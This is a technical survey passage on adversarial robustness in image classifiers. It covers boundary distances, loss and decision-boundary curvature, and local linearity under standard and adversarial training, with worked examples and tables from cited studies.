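Paiton and colleagues measured l2 distances for their ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70-16 pairs on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained networks had a training radius of 0.5. For each of the 100 test images, an optimiser minimised the sum of the reciprocal of the cross-entropy loss and a penalty on the length of the perturbation. The perturbation had to change the prediction while keeping every colour value between 0 and 1. A binary search set the strength of the penalty.

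The ResNet-50 results are accuracies at several distances. The standard model falls from 95.25% on clean images to 51.43% at a distance of 0.1 and 1.91% at 0.25. The adversarially trained model falls from 90.83% to 65.4% at 0.5 and 36.33% at 1. These percentages work out as the clean accuracy multiplied by the share of the 100 images whose boundary lies farther away than the given distance. For the standard model at 0.1, 51.43 divided by 95.25 is 0.54, or 54 images. The percentages cannot be direct counts, because both networks classify all 100 images correctly.

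Dividing every entry in this way gives the number of images still classified correctly at each distance. Paiton and colleagues searched 50 directions per image, and the table includes the first (the nearest) and the tenth.

| l2 distance | Standard, nearest direction | Standard, tenth direction | Adversarially trained, nearest direction | Adversarially trained, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
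| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

The median distance to the boundary in the nearest direction must be between 0.1 and 0.25 for the standard model and between 0.5 and 1 for the adversarially trained model. Linear interpolation between the tabulated points gives medians of about 0.11 and 0.84, so adversarial training increased the median distance roughly sevenfold or eightfold. The body of the paper and the accuracy table both show that the distances grow, although one sentence in the abstract could be read as saying that they shrink.

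The distances for the adversarially trained model also vary widely. Of the 100 images, 28 still have a boundary within the training radius of 0.5, and five have one within 0.1, which is about the typical distance for the standard model. Three images have no boundary within a distance of 2.

AutoAttack results from Xu and colleagues are similar in l-infinity. Their adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 had a clean accuracy of 85.65% on CIFAR-10 and robust accuracies of 53.20% at 8/255 and 32.94% at 12/255. By interpolation, robust accuracy falls to half the clean accuracy at about 10/255, so the median boundary distance for correctly classified images is slightly beyond the training radius of 8/255. About 38% of these images have a boundary inside the training radius.

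The pixel distance between two images is an imperfect guide to how visible the change is. In one example from Paiton and colleagues, a perturbation of length 1.12 makes a ship look like a car at first glance, while a slightly longer one, of length 1.2, leaves a horse clearly recognisable.

### Looking beyond the nearest direction

The nearest boundary point could be the tip of a narrow spike, with the classification unchanged in the rest of the neighbourhood. To test this, Paiton and colleagues searched again for the nearest boundary point, allowing only perturbations at right angles to the first. They repeated the search, keeping each new perturbation at right angles to all the previous ones, until they had 50 directions per image.

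The distance grows slowly from one direction to the next, with the largest increases in the first few. In the table, the standard model's median rises from about 0.11 in the nearest direction to 0.17 in the tenth, where 89 of the 100 images still have a boundary within 0.25. The adversarially trained model's median rises from about 0.84 to 1.5. The perturbations become noticeable at around the twentieth direction for the adversarially trained model and beyond the fiftieth for the standard one.

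To search between these directions, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random combinations of them for each image and used binary search to find the boundary along each combination. The distances again changed smoothly as the researchers added directions. This is good evidence that adversarial examples do not sit in isolated pockets, at least within the 50 directions searched, out of a possible 3,072.

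They also compared the largest distance found in the space spanned by these directions with the largest distance along the directions themselves. The ratio of the first to the second was consistently smaller for the adversarially trained model, so its boundary distance is more even between the searched directions. But its median distance grows more from the nearest to the tenth direction, by a factor of about 1.8 compared with 1.6 for the standard model.

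The comparison between directions is incomplete because many of the random combinations reached the boundary only after some colour value had left the permitted range. Paiton and colleagues excluded these points, which left at least 40% of the points for the standard model and 60% for the adversarially trained one. The excluded points are probably farther away than the others, so the sampled distances are likely to be too short, especially for the standard model. The standard model's distances would then vary even more between directions than the sample shows.

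Adversarial training also changes which classes lie nearby. For each class of image, Paiton and colleagues counted how often each other class lay across the boundary in all 50 directions, then calculated the entropy of the counts. The entropy is zero if every direction leads to the same class and highest if all the other classes are equally common. In the ResNet-50, adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten classes. The average rose from 1.52 to 1.70, with the largest increase for deer (1.41 to 1.98) and decreases for birds and ships. In the larger WideResNet, the entropy rose for only six classes.

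Paiton and colleagues interpret this as a weaker link between closeness in input space and similarity in meaning. Another possible reason is that the search extends much farther from the image in the adversarially trained model, where it may reach more classes. Comparing both models at the same distance would not easily settle the question, because the adversarially trained model has almost no boundaries at distances where the standard model has many.

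Researchers can also measure the distance along directions chosen in advance. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, split images into spatial frequencies, from broad patches of brightness to fine detail, and used a version of DeepFool that could change only one band at a time. In standard MNIST and ImageNet networks, the boundary was close in low frequencies and far in high ones, while in CIFAR-10 networks the distances were more uniform.

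Adversarial training increased the distances most in high frequencies on all three datasets. This is surprising for CIFAR-10 because the training perturbations were almost entirely low-frequency. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that small changes to the training images in some directions can make a network ignore features in other directions. They also trained CIFAR-10 networks on images without high frequencies, and the boundary moved far away in those frequencies without any adversarial training. A large distance in some direction can therefore mean that the network does not use the information there.

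### How the distance changes during training

Early studies found that the average distance shrank during ordinary training. Wu and Yu trained logistic regression to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart, where the linear formula gives every distance exactly. The smallest distance to the boundary kept growing while the average kept falling, even after the training error reached zero.

The smallest distance grows because gradient descent on logistic regression gradually approaches the boundary with the largest gap to the closest example. A theorem guarantees this when a straight boundary can separate the two classes. The fall in the average can be explained by the first gradient step if the weights start at zero. That step points along the sum of the images, with those of one class counted as negative. This direction gives the largest possible average distance, counting distances for misclassified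 images as negative, so any later change of direction can only reduce the average.

Wu and Yu saw the same pattern in deep networks on CIFAR-10, using their estimated distances. They argue that standard training gives up average distance to gain accuracy, and that average distance is the better guide to robustness. They don't claim this trade-off is unavoidable, and it disappears on some artificial datasets.

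Mickisch and colleagues used DeepFool to track the distance to the decision boundary during training for 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images. In a convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, the average distance rose sharply in the first epoch and then declined over the remaining 39. The decline was about the same for training and test images and occurred while the test error was still falling, which is evidence against overfitting as the cause.

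They then replaced half of each training batch with PGD examples. The average distance stayed fairly high on Fashion-MNIST, declining only slightly. In a network trained on MNIST, it rose slightly and ended nearly twice as high as with standard training. The abstract also mentions CIFAR-10, but the paper leaves those results to a future version. DeepFool gives only upper bounds, so part of a change over time could come from the attack working better or worse. This is unlikely to explain the whole decline under standard training, given the exact results for logistic regression.

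In both kinds of training, misclassified images lay closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and the boundary kept moving towards them. Mickisch and colleagues suggest that the cross-entropy loss pulls the boundary towards misclassified images to correct them. Once the boundary passes an image, that image counts as correct but is still very close to it. This would lower the average distance for correctly classified images, although the researchers did not think it explained the whole decline.

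An average can stay level while individual distances change in opposite directions. To study this, Xu and colleagues derived the speed at which the boundary moves away from an image:

speed = (∇_θ φ · θ′) / ‖∇ₓφ‖_q

Here φ is the logit margin at the nearest boundary point, where it equals zero, and θ′ is the rate at which training changes the weights. The numerator is how fast the margin rises at that fixed point. Dividing by the margin's slope with respect to the pixels converts the change in margin into a distance, as in the linear formula. A positive speed means the boundary is moving away from the image.

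They applied the formula to a single adversarial training update of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, at a radius of 8/255. One experiment started from a partly trained standard model and the other from a partly trained robust one. Among correctly classified images less than 8/255 from the boundary, the boundary was moving closer to 28.8% in the first experiment and 29.4% in the second, even though the update used those images. They found boundary points by running FAB for 100 steps and kept only those that passed their checks.

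These figures describe one update on one batch from each starting point. An image that loses distance in one update may regain it in the next, so the result does not imply that 29% of vulnerable images end up closer to the boundary after adversarial training.

Xu and colleagues also designed DyART, a training method that prioritizes the images closest to the boundary. Starting from the standard model, DyART reduced the share of images that lost distance from 29.2% to 15.3% among those with a boundary closer than 4/255. In full training runs with a WideResNet-28-10, however, its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 54.69%, compared with 53.20% for ordinary adversarial training. The boundary therefore does move in conflicting ways, but this seems to explain only a small part of the remaining vulnerability.

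The 2026 work adds detail about fully trained networks. Paiton and colleagues cover many directions around each image, and Scionis and colleagues cover many attacks and radii. Applying these methods at successive stages of training would show whether the images that lose distance to the decision boundary early in training regain it later.

### Where distance measurements mislead

A weak attack makes the boundary look farther away than it is. In Wu and Yu's experiments, one convolutional network with standard training kept 87.5% accuracy on MNIST at an l2 radius of 2, even after 1,000 steps of PGD. If that were its true robust accuracy, the average distance would be at least 0.875 × 2 = 1.75, but their gradient-based estimate was 1.01. The accuracy also barely fell as the radius doubled from 1 to 2, whereas a simpler network dropped from 49.2% to 5.1%. PGD probably failed on the convolutional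 network, although the gradient-based estimate could also be wrong. Comparisons between standard and adversarially trained models are especially likely to mislead if the attack works less well on one of them.

Clipping causes a different problem when researchers search in several directions. Many programs keep an image valid by resetting any colour value above 1 to 1 and any value below 0 to 0, which can change the direction of a perturbation. For example, suppose an image has two colour values, 0.5 and 0.9, and researchers apply the perturbations (0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, −0.3) separately. These are at right angles, but the first would raise 0.9 to 1.2, so clipping changes it to (0.3, 0.1) and reduces the angle between them to about 63 degrees.

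Paiton and colleagues examined two earlier methods that clip in this way, using 100 MNIST images, and found that no two perturbations were still at right angles after clipping. Counts of independent adversarial directions from those methods are therefore unreliable. Their own optimiser avoids the problem by enforcing the pixel limits while keeping the perturbations at right angles. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues avoid it by ignoring the pixel limits, which suits a study of the boundary itself. The distances they measure can be shorter than the distance to the nearest valid image across the boundary, so the two kinds of distance are not interchangeable.

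Finally, an average doesn't show how many images are almost on the boundary. In the l-infinity results of Xu and colleagues, adversarial training gave a median distance of about 10/255, but at least 7.7% of the correctly classified images had an adversarial example within 2/255. A single number also can't show how the ranking of training methods changes with the radius. At a radius of 4/255, ordinary adversarial training had a robust accuracy of 71.2%, slightly above the 70.7% of TRADES, a variant that explicitly balances clean and robust accuracy. At 16/255, TRADES led by 21.6% to 16.1%. Scionis and colleagues found that such reversals are common. When they moved away from RobustBench's usual l2 radius, 17 CIFAR-10 defences changed rank by at least five places. They recommend publishing the whole curve of robust accuracy against radius, which shows both the typical distance and the share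 of images very close to the boundary.

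## Measuring the curvature of the loss and of the boundary

Loss curvature can be large even when boundary curvature is zero. In the earlier logistic regression example, multiplying the scores by ten raised the loss curvature at the boundary from 0.25 to 25, but the boundary stayed flat.

Researchers sometimes use the curvature of the loss as a stand-in for the curvature of the boundary. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) estimates boundary curvature from the second derivatives of the loss because calculating it directly takes a lot of compute. This may be good enough for following one network during an attack, but it is unreliable for comparing a standard model with an adversarially trained one, since their logits usually differ in scale.

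### The Hessian of the loss

For a CIFAR-10 network, the Hessian H of the loss with respect to the image is a table with 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for colour value i changes as colour value j goes up. Near the image, the loss is approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ·∇ₓL + ½ δᵀHδ

The first two terms are the straight-line estimate behind FGSM, and the third is the correction for curvature.

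H is symmetric, so it has 3,072 eigenvalues, each with a direction called its eigenvector. Moving a distance t along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ adds λt²/2 to the straight-line estimate of the loss. For example, with λ = 20 and t = 0.5, curvature adds 2.5 to the loss, which is enough to turn a confident correct prediction into a wrong one.

Differentiating the cross-entropy loss twice splits the Hessian into two parts:

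H = W (diag(p) − ppᵀ) Wᵀ + Σ_k (p_k − y_k) ∇²f_k

Here y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The part with W, whose columns are the gradients of the logits, is Singla and colleagues' formula for ReLU networks. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, prove that the eigenvalues of diag(p) − ppᵀ never exceed ½, so this part has no eigenvalue above half the square of W's largest singular value. It can therefore be large only if the logits are steep. The sum over k contains the second derivatives of the logits and is zero at almost every image in a ReLU network.

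Only the sum over k measures the curvature of the network itself. Adversarial training could therefore lower the loss curvature by making the logits less steep, by making them closer to linear, or by changing the probabilities. Most published measurements give the total loss curvature, which doesn't separate these effects.

### Estimating the Hessian from gradients

The full table has about 9.4 million entries for every image. Researchers usually avoid it and compute products of H with a chosen vector z, which require only gradients. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use

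Hz ≈ (∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x)) / h

Suppose an image has only two colour values, and the gradient changes from (3, 1) at the image to (5, 0) after a step along z with h = 0.5. Then Hz is approximately (4, −2).

Software can also compute the product exactly, as the limit when the step size h approaches zero, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues keep h finite to measure curvature over the distances that matter for attacks.

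The image moves a distance of h times the length of z. If z has 3,072 independent standard normal entries, its length is about 55. With h = 0.01 and colour values from 0 to 1, the image then moves by about 0.55, slightly more than the usual l2 radius. It moves by only 0.01 if z is scaled to length 1. Two studies that both report h = 0.01 may therefore measure curvature at very different scales.

Power iteration uses these products to find the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value:

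1. Start with a random vector z of length 1.
2. Compute Hz.
3. Rescale the result to length 1 and use it as the new z.
4. Repeat until z settles, then compute zᵀHz.

Each multiplication stretches the part of z along the top eigenvector more than any other part, so z gradually turns toward that eigenvector. For example, a 2 × 2 Hessian with 3 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere has eigenvalues 4 and 2. Starting from (1, 0), the estimates of the top eigenvalue are 3, 3.6, 3.88 and 3.97, so stopping early underestimates it. A related method, Lanczos iteration, combines the vectors from all the steps and returns several of the top eigenvalues together. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026), a study of poisoned training data, applies it to Hessians over 3,072 inputs.

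The absolute value of the top eigenvalue is the spectral norm of H. Another common summary is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. We can estimate it without finding any eigenvalues, because the average of ‖Hz‖² equals that sum when the entries of z are independent standard normal numbers. In the 2 × 2 example, the sum is 4² + 2² = 20. The estimate is noisy when one eigenvalue dominates, since the standard deviation of a single ‖Hz‖² is then 1.4 times the average. Averaging over 100 random vectors reduces the error to 14%.

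The Frobenius and spectral norms can rank networks differently. A Hessian with a single nonzero eigenvalue of 10 has the same Frobenius norm as one with a hundred eigenvalues of 1, but its spectral norm is ten times as large. An attacker chooses the direction, so the spectral norm is usually more relevant. Srinivas and colleagues prefer it because it never exceeds the Frobenius norm and therefore gives tighter guarantees.

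### Normalised curvature

Srinivas and colleagues define normalised curvature as

C(x) = ‖H‖₂ / (‖∇ₓL‖₂ + c)

where ‖H‖₂ is the spectral norm and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The unit of C is one over distance, so 1/C is itself a distance. It is roughly how far the image can move before the gradient may have changed by as much as its own length. If C is 2, that distance is 0.5. This holds only while the Hessian stays about the same, and C at the clean image gives no guarantee about the rest of the neighbourhood.

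C divides the Hessian norm by the gradient norm, which keeps a robust network from seeming more linear just because its gradients are small. Srinivas and colleagues also found that C was similar on training and test images, while the raw Hessian norm differed between the two.

But C still depends on the scale of the logits. In two-class logistic regression with weights w, C equals p‖w‖ when c is negligible, where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. For a confident correct prediction, this is almost exactly ‖w‖, the steepness of the score. The loss can therefore have any normalised curvature even though the score is linear. Very confident networks can also have gradients much smaller than c, in which case the choice of c largely determines C.

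### Loss curvature before and after adversarial training

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made the earliest comparison covered here, in 2018. Besides their CIFAR-10 network, they took a ResNet-18 trained on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and fine-tuned it on adversarial examples for 10 epochs. At 100 random test images they estimated all 3,072 eigenvalues by finite differences, sorted them, and averaged the sorted lists to get what they call a curvature profile.

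Only a few eigenvalues in each profile were large, and adversarial fine-tuning strongly reduced the curvature on both datasets. The small number is not very surprising, because the exact Hessian of the loss for a ten-class ReLU network has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues. Finite differences also include the changes in slope where the network's linear pieces meet, but these evidently did not add large curvature in many more directions.

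Fine-tuning also aligned the gradient much more closely with the most curved direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the absolute cosine of the angle between the gradient and the top eigenvector, averaged over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. It rose from 0.43 before fine-tuning to 0.90 after, which corresponds to angles of about 65 and 26 degrees. Two random directions in this space would have a cosine of about 0.02. Their theoretical bound linking curvature to robustness is tightest when the gradient and the top eigenvector point along the same line.

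Two-class logistic regression suggests one possible reason for the rise. In that model, the gradient and the only curved direction both lie along the weight vector w, so the cosine is exactly 1. A network with nearly linear logits near the image and one main rival class might give a value like 0.90. Much of the remaining curvature would then come from softmax. The profiles alone cannot confirm this because they show the total Hessian and do not correct for the gradient or the logits.

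Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, measured normalised curvature on a much larger scale. They compared three Swin Transformers, which are image networks with smooth activation functions, trained on ImageNet. The first had standard training, the second had adversarial training with three PGD steps, and the third was trained only on unperturbed images, with a penalty on the size of the input gradient added to the loss. The table gives averages over 3,200 validation images, with the standard deviation between images in brackets.

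| Quantity | Standard | Gradient penalty | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 84.19% | 77.78% | 77.20% |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack, 4/255 | 0.00% | 51.58% | 56.16% |
| Gradient norm | 28.7 (93.8) | 0.31 (0.67) | 0.31 (0.44) |
| Hessian spectral norm | 10⁶ (10⁷) | 0.79 (3.25) | 0.75 (1.71) |
| Normalised curvature | 10⁴ (10⁵) | 2.15 (1.72) | 2.17 (1.83) |

The adversarially trained network has a gradient norm about 90 times smaller than the standard network's, a Hessian norm more than a million times smaller and a normalised curvature about 4,600 times smaller. The large standard deviations reflect differences between images. With 3,200 images, the uncertainty in the standard network's average curvature is about a fifth of that average, too small to explain the drop. But a few extreme images contribute much of the average, so the factor of 4,600 does not describe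 a typical image.

Shallower logits probably explain only part of the drop. If the logits became 90 times shallower and the probabilities stayed the same, the gradient would shrink by a factor of 90 and normalised curvature by at most the same factor. The remaining factor of about 50 would have to come from straighter logits or different probabilities. This calculation is rough because it compares two badly skewed averages.

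Curvature at the clean image does not distinguish the adversarially trained network from the network with the gradient penalty. The adversarially trained network is more robust, but its average normalised curvature is 0.02 higher, a gap smaller than the uncertainty of about 0.03 in either average. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found the opposite order in a separate sample of 1,000 images.

The network trained with a gradient penalty and the adversarially trained network behave differently a short distance from the original image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved each image step by step towards an adversarial example generated with PGD, and measured the loss, gradient and curvature along the way. Curvature rose much more sharply in the network with the gradient penalty, and its loss and gradient soon overtook those of the adversarially trained network. The gradients of both robust networks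 grew considerably along the path, so neither network is close to linear over the whole radius.

To save time, they ran only two steps of power iteration on this path, starting from the gradient. So few steps give a better estimate when the gradient is already close to the top eigenvector. If the alignment that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found in ResNet-18 also holds for these transformers, the method underestimates the curvature of the standard network most, and the true difference between it and the robust networks would be larger than the measured one.

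Curvature also varies among adversarially trained networks. You and Lee replaced the usual loss on perturbed images with an upper bound on it:

L(x) + Δf·∇_f L + ¼‖Δf‖²

Here Δf is the change in the logits that the perturbation causes, and ∇_f L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. The top eigenvalue of the input Hessian, averaged over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, was generally smaller for ResNet-18 networks trained with the new loss than for those trained without it. For ordinary PGD training, the new loss also raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.33% to 49.91%, but lowered clean accuracy from 81.53% to 80.24%.

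You and Lee attribute the added robustness to the flatter loss surface. However, the last term of their loss penalises any change in the logits, so it may lower the eigenvalues by making the logits shallower. Measuring normalised curvature and boundary curvature in the same networks would help distinguish between these possibilities. In one case, the new loss reduced accuracy under AutoAttack from 43.34% to 38.48% when used with a fast method that takes a single FGSM step from a random starting point.

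### The curvature of a decision boundary

The boundary between classes i and j is the level set F = 0, where F = f_i − f_j is the difference between their logits. For a CIFAR-10 network, this is a 3,071-dimensional surface in the 3,072-dimensional input space. At any point on the surface, the gradient ∇F is perpendicular to it, and the tangent directions are those perpendicular to ∇F.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, give the curvature of the boundary along a tangent direction v as

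κ(v) = vᵀH_F v / (‖v‖² ‖∇F‖)

where H_F is the Hessian of F. The sign depends on which side of the boundary one measures from.

For example, if F(x) = x₁² + x₂² − r², the boundary is a circle of radius r. At the point (r, 0), the gradient is (2r, 0), the Hessian has 2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, and the tangent direction is (0, 1). The curvature formula gives 2/(2r) = 1/r. For r = 10, the curvature is 0.1, and a step of length 1 along the tangent ends about 0.05 from the circle, which is half the curvature.

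In higher dimensions, curvature depends on direction. The shape operator is a matrix that describes how the perpendicular to a surface turns as one moves along it. Its eigenvalues are the principal curvatures, and its eigenvectors are the principal directions. On an ordinary sphere of radius r, both principal curvatures are 1/r. On a cylinder of radius r, one is 1/r (around it) and the other is 0 (along it). The mean curvature is the average of the principal curvatures. It is a poor test of flatness by itself, because a saddle with principal curvatures of 5 and −5 has a mean curvature of zero.

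Paiton and colleagues count curvature as positive where the boundary bends towards the image, as a circle around the image would, and negative where it bends away. At the boundary point nearest to the image, negative curvature has no limit, but positive curvature can't exceed 1/d, where d is the distance from the image to that point. If the boundary curled around the image more tightly than that, some other part of it would be closer.

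The limit on positive curvature at the nearest boundary point is the reciprocal of the distance to that point. The median distances estimated earlier for the ResNet-50 pair were about 0.11 for the standard model and 0.84 for the adversarially trained one, which give limits of about 9 and 1.2. Moving the boundary outward can therefore force some flattening. More generally, enlarging a shape sevenfold divides all its curvatures by seven without changing its proportions. Multiplying curvature by distance would show whether the boundary has changed shape or only size.

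Some papers define "curvature" differently. For each point on the boundary, *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) finds the largest ball that touches the point and fits within the region on one side of the boundary. Its curvature measure is one over the smallest of these balls' radii. For a circle of radius r, this also gives 1/r when the ball lies inside. But if a class region is a slab of thickness 2 between two flat boundaries, the largest ball inside has radius 1, so the measure is 1 although every principal curvature is 0. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) uses "principal curvature" to mean the curvature along a shared direction, averaged over many images. It also points out that the curvature of a ReLU network's boundary is either zero or undefined at every point.

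### The dispute over formulas

Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier studies used different formulas for boundary curvature without deriving them, and often got wrong results. They list four examples. In 2016, Ben Poole and colleagues used PH_FP/‖∇F‖, where the matrix P removes the part of a vector along the gradient. A 2018 paper by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues on universal perturbations (single perturbations that fool a network on many images) used PH_FP without dividing by the gradient norm. Another study by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, on curvature regularization, used the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss. Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 doctoral thesis did divide by the gradient norm but wrote P as I − ∇F∇Fᵀ, which removes the gradient direction only if ∇F has length 1.

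Paiton and colleagues start from the boundary itself. Near a boundary point they write one coordinate as a function g of all the others, and calculate the shape operator from the first and second derivatives of g:

s = −(I + ∇g∇gᵀ)⁻¹ H_g / √(1 + ‖∇g‖²)

At the top of the circle, where x₂ = √(r² − x₁²), the slope of g is 0 and its second derivative is −1/r, so s = 1/r. At the side of the circle, the slope is infinite and the formula can't be applied. Rotating the coordinates solves this, and Paiton and colleagues recommend doing so for numerical stability.

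They tested their method and two of the older formulas on spheres with 2, 5 and 10 dimensions and radii r of 0.1, 1 and 10, where every principal curvature should be 1/r. Their method's errors were practically zero. For a circle of radius 1, the formula of Poole and colleagues had an average error of 0.5, and the thesis formula had one of 24.

Working through the circle example by hand shows that some of the older formulas deserve milder criticism. The table lists the eigenvalues of each matrix at the point (r, 0), assuming for the undivided version that P removes the gradient direction completely.

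| Formula | Along the circle | Perpendicular to the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Poole and colleagues, 2016 | 1/r | 0 |
| Undivided version, 2018 | 2 | 0 |
| Thesis, 2019 | 1/r | (1 − 4r²)²/r |
| Paiton and colleagues, 2026 | 1/r | none |

The formula of Poole and colleagues is correct along the boundary. Its matrix has one row and one column too many, so it gives an extra eigenvalue of zero for the perpendicular direction, where boundary curvature is undefined. Counting that zero as a wrong curvature accounts for all of the reported error, which equals 1/r divided by the number of dimensions in all nine tests. In 3,072 dimensions, the extra zero changes the mean curvature by about 0.03%. Paiton and colleagues derive the same expression for tangent directions before they rewrite the boundary as a function.

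They also compared the formulas on a hyperboloid, using the product of the principal curvatures. If a formula gives an extra zero curvature, the product is zero whatever the other curvatures are, so this test cannot show whether the formula is right along the boundary.

The other objections are stronger. The undivided version gives 2 for a circle of any size and changes with the scale of the logits, so it cannot be used to compare networks. The Hessian of the cross-entropy loss measures the curvature of a different surface. The thesis formula is correct along a circle, but on a less symmetrical boundary its faulty P can mix the perpendicular direction into the tangent ones. Calculated by hand, the formula's average error for the circle of radius 1 is 4, but Paiton and colleagues report 24, so their code may have implemented it differently. They acknowledge that the earlier studies may have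 calculated the right curvature for their own purposes.

Fawzi and colleagues make the same error in P in their 2017 paper, but they give the correct formula for κ(v). They describe P as a projection, which suggests that their code used a gradient of length 1. If it did, the error doesn't affect their results.

### Flatter boundaries after adversarial training

In earlier work on standard networks, Fawzi and colleagues measured the curvature of the decision boundary in two small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 validation images. Most principal curvatures were close to zero, but the boundary curved noticeably in a small number of directions, more often negatively than positively.

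The curved directions were largely the same for different images. Fawzi and colleagues identified 200 of them from 100 training images, and the boundary near unseen images also curved most along the leading directions. The networks were much more sensitive to noise within these 200 directions than to noise outside them. Adversarial perturbations also tend to point in directions where the boundary is curved. Projecting them onto the 200 directions preserved 60% to 64% of their length, compared with 25% for random noise.

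For adversarially trained networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed the boundary itself only in pictures. These were cross-sections through an image, with the perpendicular to the boundary as one axis and a random direction as the other, and the boundaries looked flatter after fine-tuning. Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary's curvature for the ResNet-50 pair, retrained with a smooth activation function. They used 50 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images and ten adversarial directions per image, which were mutually perpendicular, as in their distance measurements.

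Adversarial training made the boundary flatter near the images and, to a lesser extent, at points on the boundary between two test images. In both networks, the boundary had a higher mean curvature at the adversarial points than between test images, and every point had some positive and some negative principal curvatures. The standard network's boundary tended towards negative mean curvature close to the images, in line with what Fawzi and colleagues had found.

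To measure curvature within a chosen set of directions, Paiton and colleagues restrict the shape operator s to them. If the rows of a matrix Q are orthonormal vectors in those directions, the restricted operator is QsQᵀ. Curvature was much larger in the space spanned by adversarial directions than in the space spanned by random ones, and so was the difference between the standard and the adversarially trained network.

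A boundary that curves in only a few directions should have a low average curvature over random tangent directions. Suppose ten principal curvatures are 5 and the other 3,061 are 0. The average is then 50/3,071, or about 0.016. Reducing the ten curvatures from 5 to 1 changes the boundary a lot but lowers the average only to about 0.003. A study that samples random directions could easily miss this flattening.

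The pattern also held for the WideResNet-70-16, although that test covered only ten images and eight directions each because of the computation required. All these figures are raw curvatures, so they don't show how much of the flattening follows from the larger distance to the boundary. The smaller change at points between test images suggests the effect is strongest where adversarial training acts most directly.

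### Curvature of internal representations

"Curvature" has another meaning in research on video. As a network processes successive frames, one layer's activations trace a path through a high-dimensional space. If x_t is the list of that layer's activations for frame t and v_t = x_t − x_{t−1}, the curvature at frame t is the angle between v_t and v_{t+1}. For example, a path through the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) has a curvature of 90 degrees at the middle point.

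This angle doesn't involve the loss, the boundary or second derivatives, and even a linear layer can change it. A layer that keeps (1, 0) fixed and maps (0, 1) to (1, 1) reduces the turn in the example to 45 degrees.

*Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations* (Harrington, DuTell and colleagues, 2023) reports that adversarially trained image classifiers represent successive video frames along straighter paths than standard classifiers do. Most of these paths are also straighter than the path of the raw pixels. In networks that label every pixel of an image, adversarial training straightened the paths only slightly, and they remained more curved than the input. Harrington and colleagues suggest that straight paths help when the right answer stays the same from frame to frame, as an object's class usually does, but not when the output has to follow every movement.

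## Measuring how linear the loss is and spotting false robustness

The two robust ImageNet networks had almost the same curvature at the clean image, but a short distance away, the loss curved more sharply in the network with the gradient penalty. Attacks can move the image that far, so researchers also measure how much the loss departs from a straight line over the whole attack radius. The same measurements help identify networks that seem robust only because their gradients point the attack in the wrong direction.

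### The largest error within the radius

Qin and colleagues define the local linearity error as the largest gap, anywhere within the radius, between the true loss and the straight-line prediction from the clean image:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇ₓL(x) |

To find the largest gap, they run 50 steps of PGD on the gap instead of on the loss. The gap and its slope are both zero at the clean image, so the search has to start away from it. The search can miss the largest gap, so the measured value is a lower bound. Underestimating the gap, like overestimating the boundary distance, makes a network look better than it is.

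Suppose the loss along a line is L(t) = 0.2 + 3t + 20t², where t is the signed distance from the image, and the radius is 0.1. At t = 0.1, the straight-line prediction is 0.5 and the true loss is 0.7, a gap of 0.2. The gap at t = −0.1 is the same, so γ = 0.2. This is half the second derivative, which is 40 everywhere, times the squared radius. Doubling the radius raises γ to 0.8 but leaves the second derivative at 40.

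In a ReLU network, γ can be large even when the curvature at the image is zero. If the loss has slope 3 up to t = 0.05 and slope 23 beyond it, its second derivative at the image is zero, but at t = 0.1 the loss is 1.0 higher than the straight-line prediction.

Qin and colleagues prove that a perturbation can change the loss by at most |δ·∇ₓL| + γ. For example, if the clean loss is 0.1, the gradient term never exceeds 0.2 and γ is 0.1, the loss is at most 0.4. The correct class then keeps a probability of at least 0.67, so the prediction cannot change. This would certify robustness if γ were exact, but the search gives only a lower bound on γ.

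The error also depends on the scale of the logits. In the earlier logistic regression example, with a score of 1 and weights of length 1, γ is 0.26 at a radius of 1.5. Multiplying the scores by ten raises γ to 5.0 without changing any prediction. At a radius of 0.5, the same multiplication lowers γ from 0.026 to 0.006.

### How many PGD steps training needs

Qin and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 PGD steps at a radius of 8/255, and measured γ on the training images during training. They then tested each network with a strong attack that targets every wrong class in turn.

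| PGD steps in training | Order of magnitude of γ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
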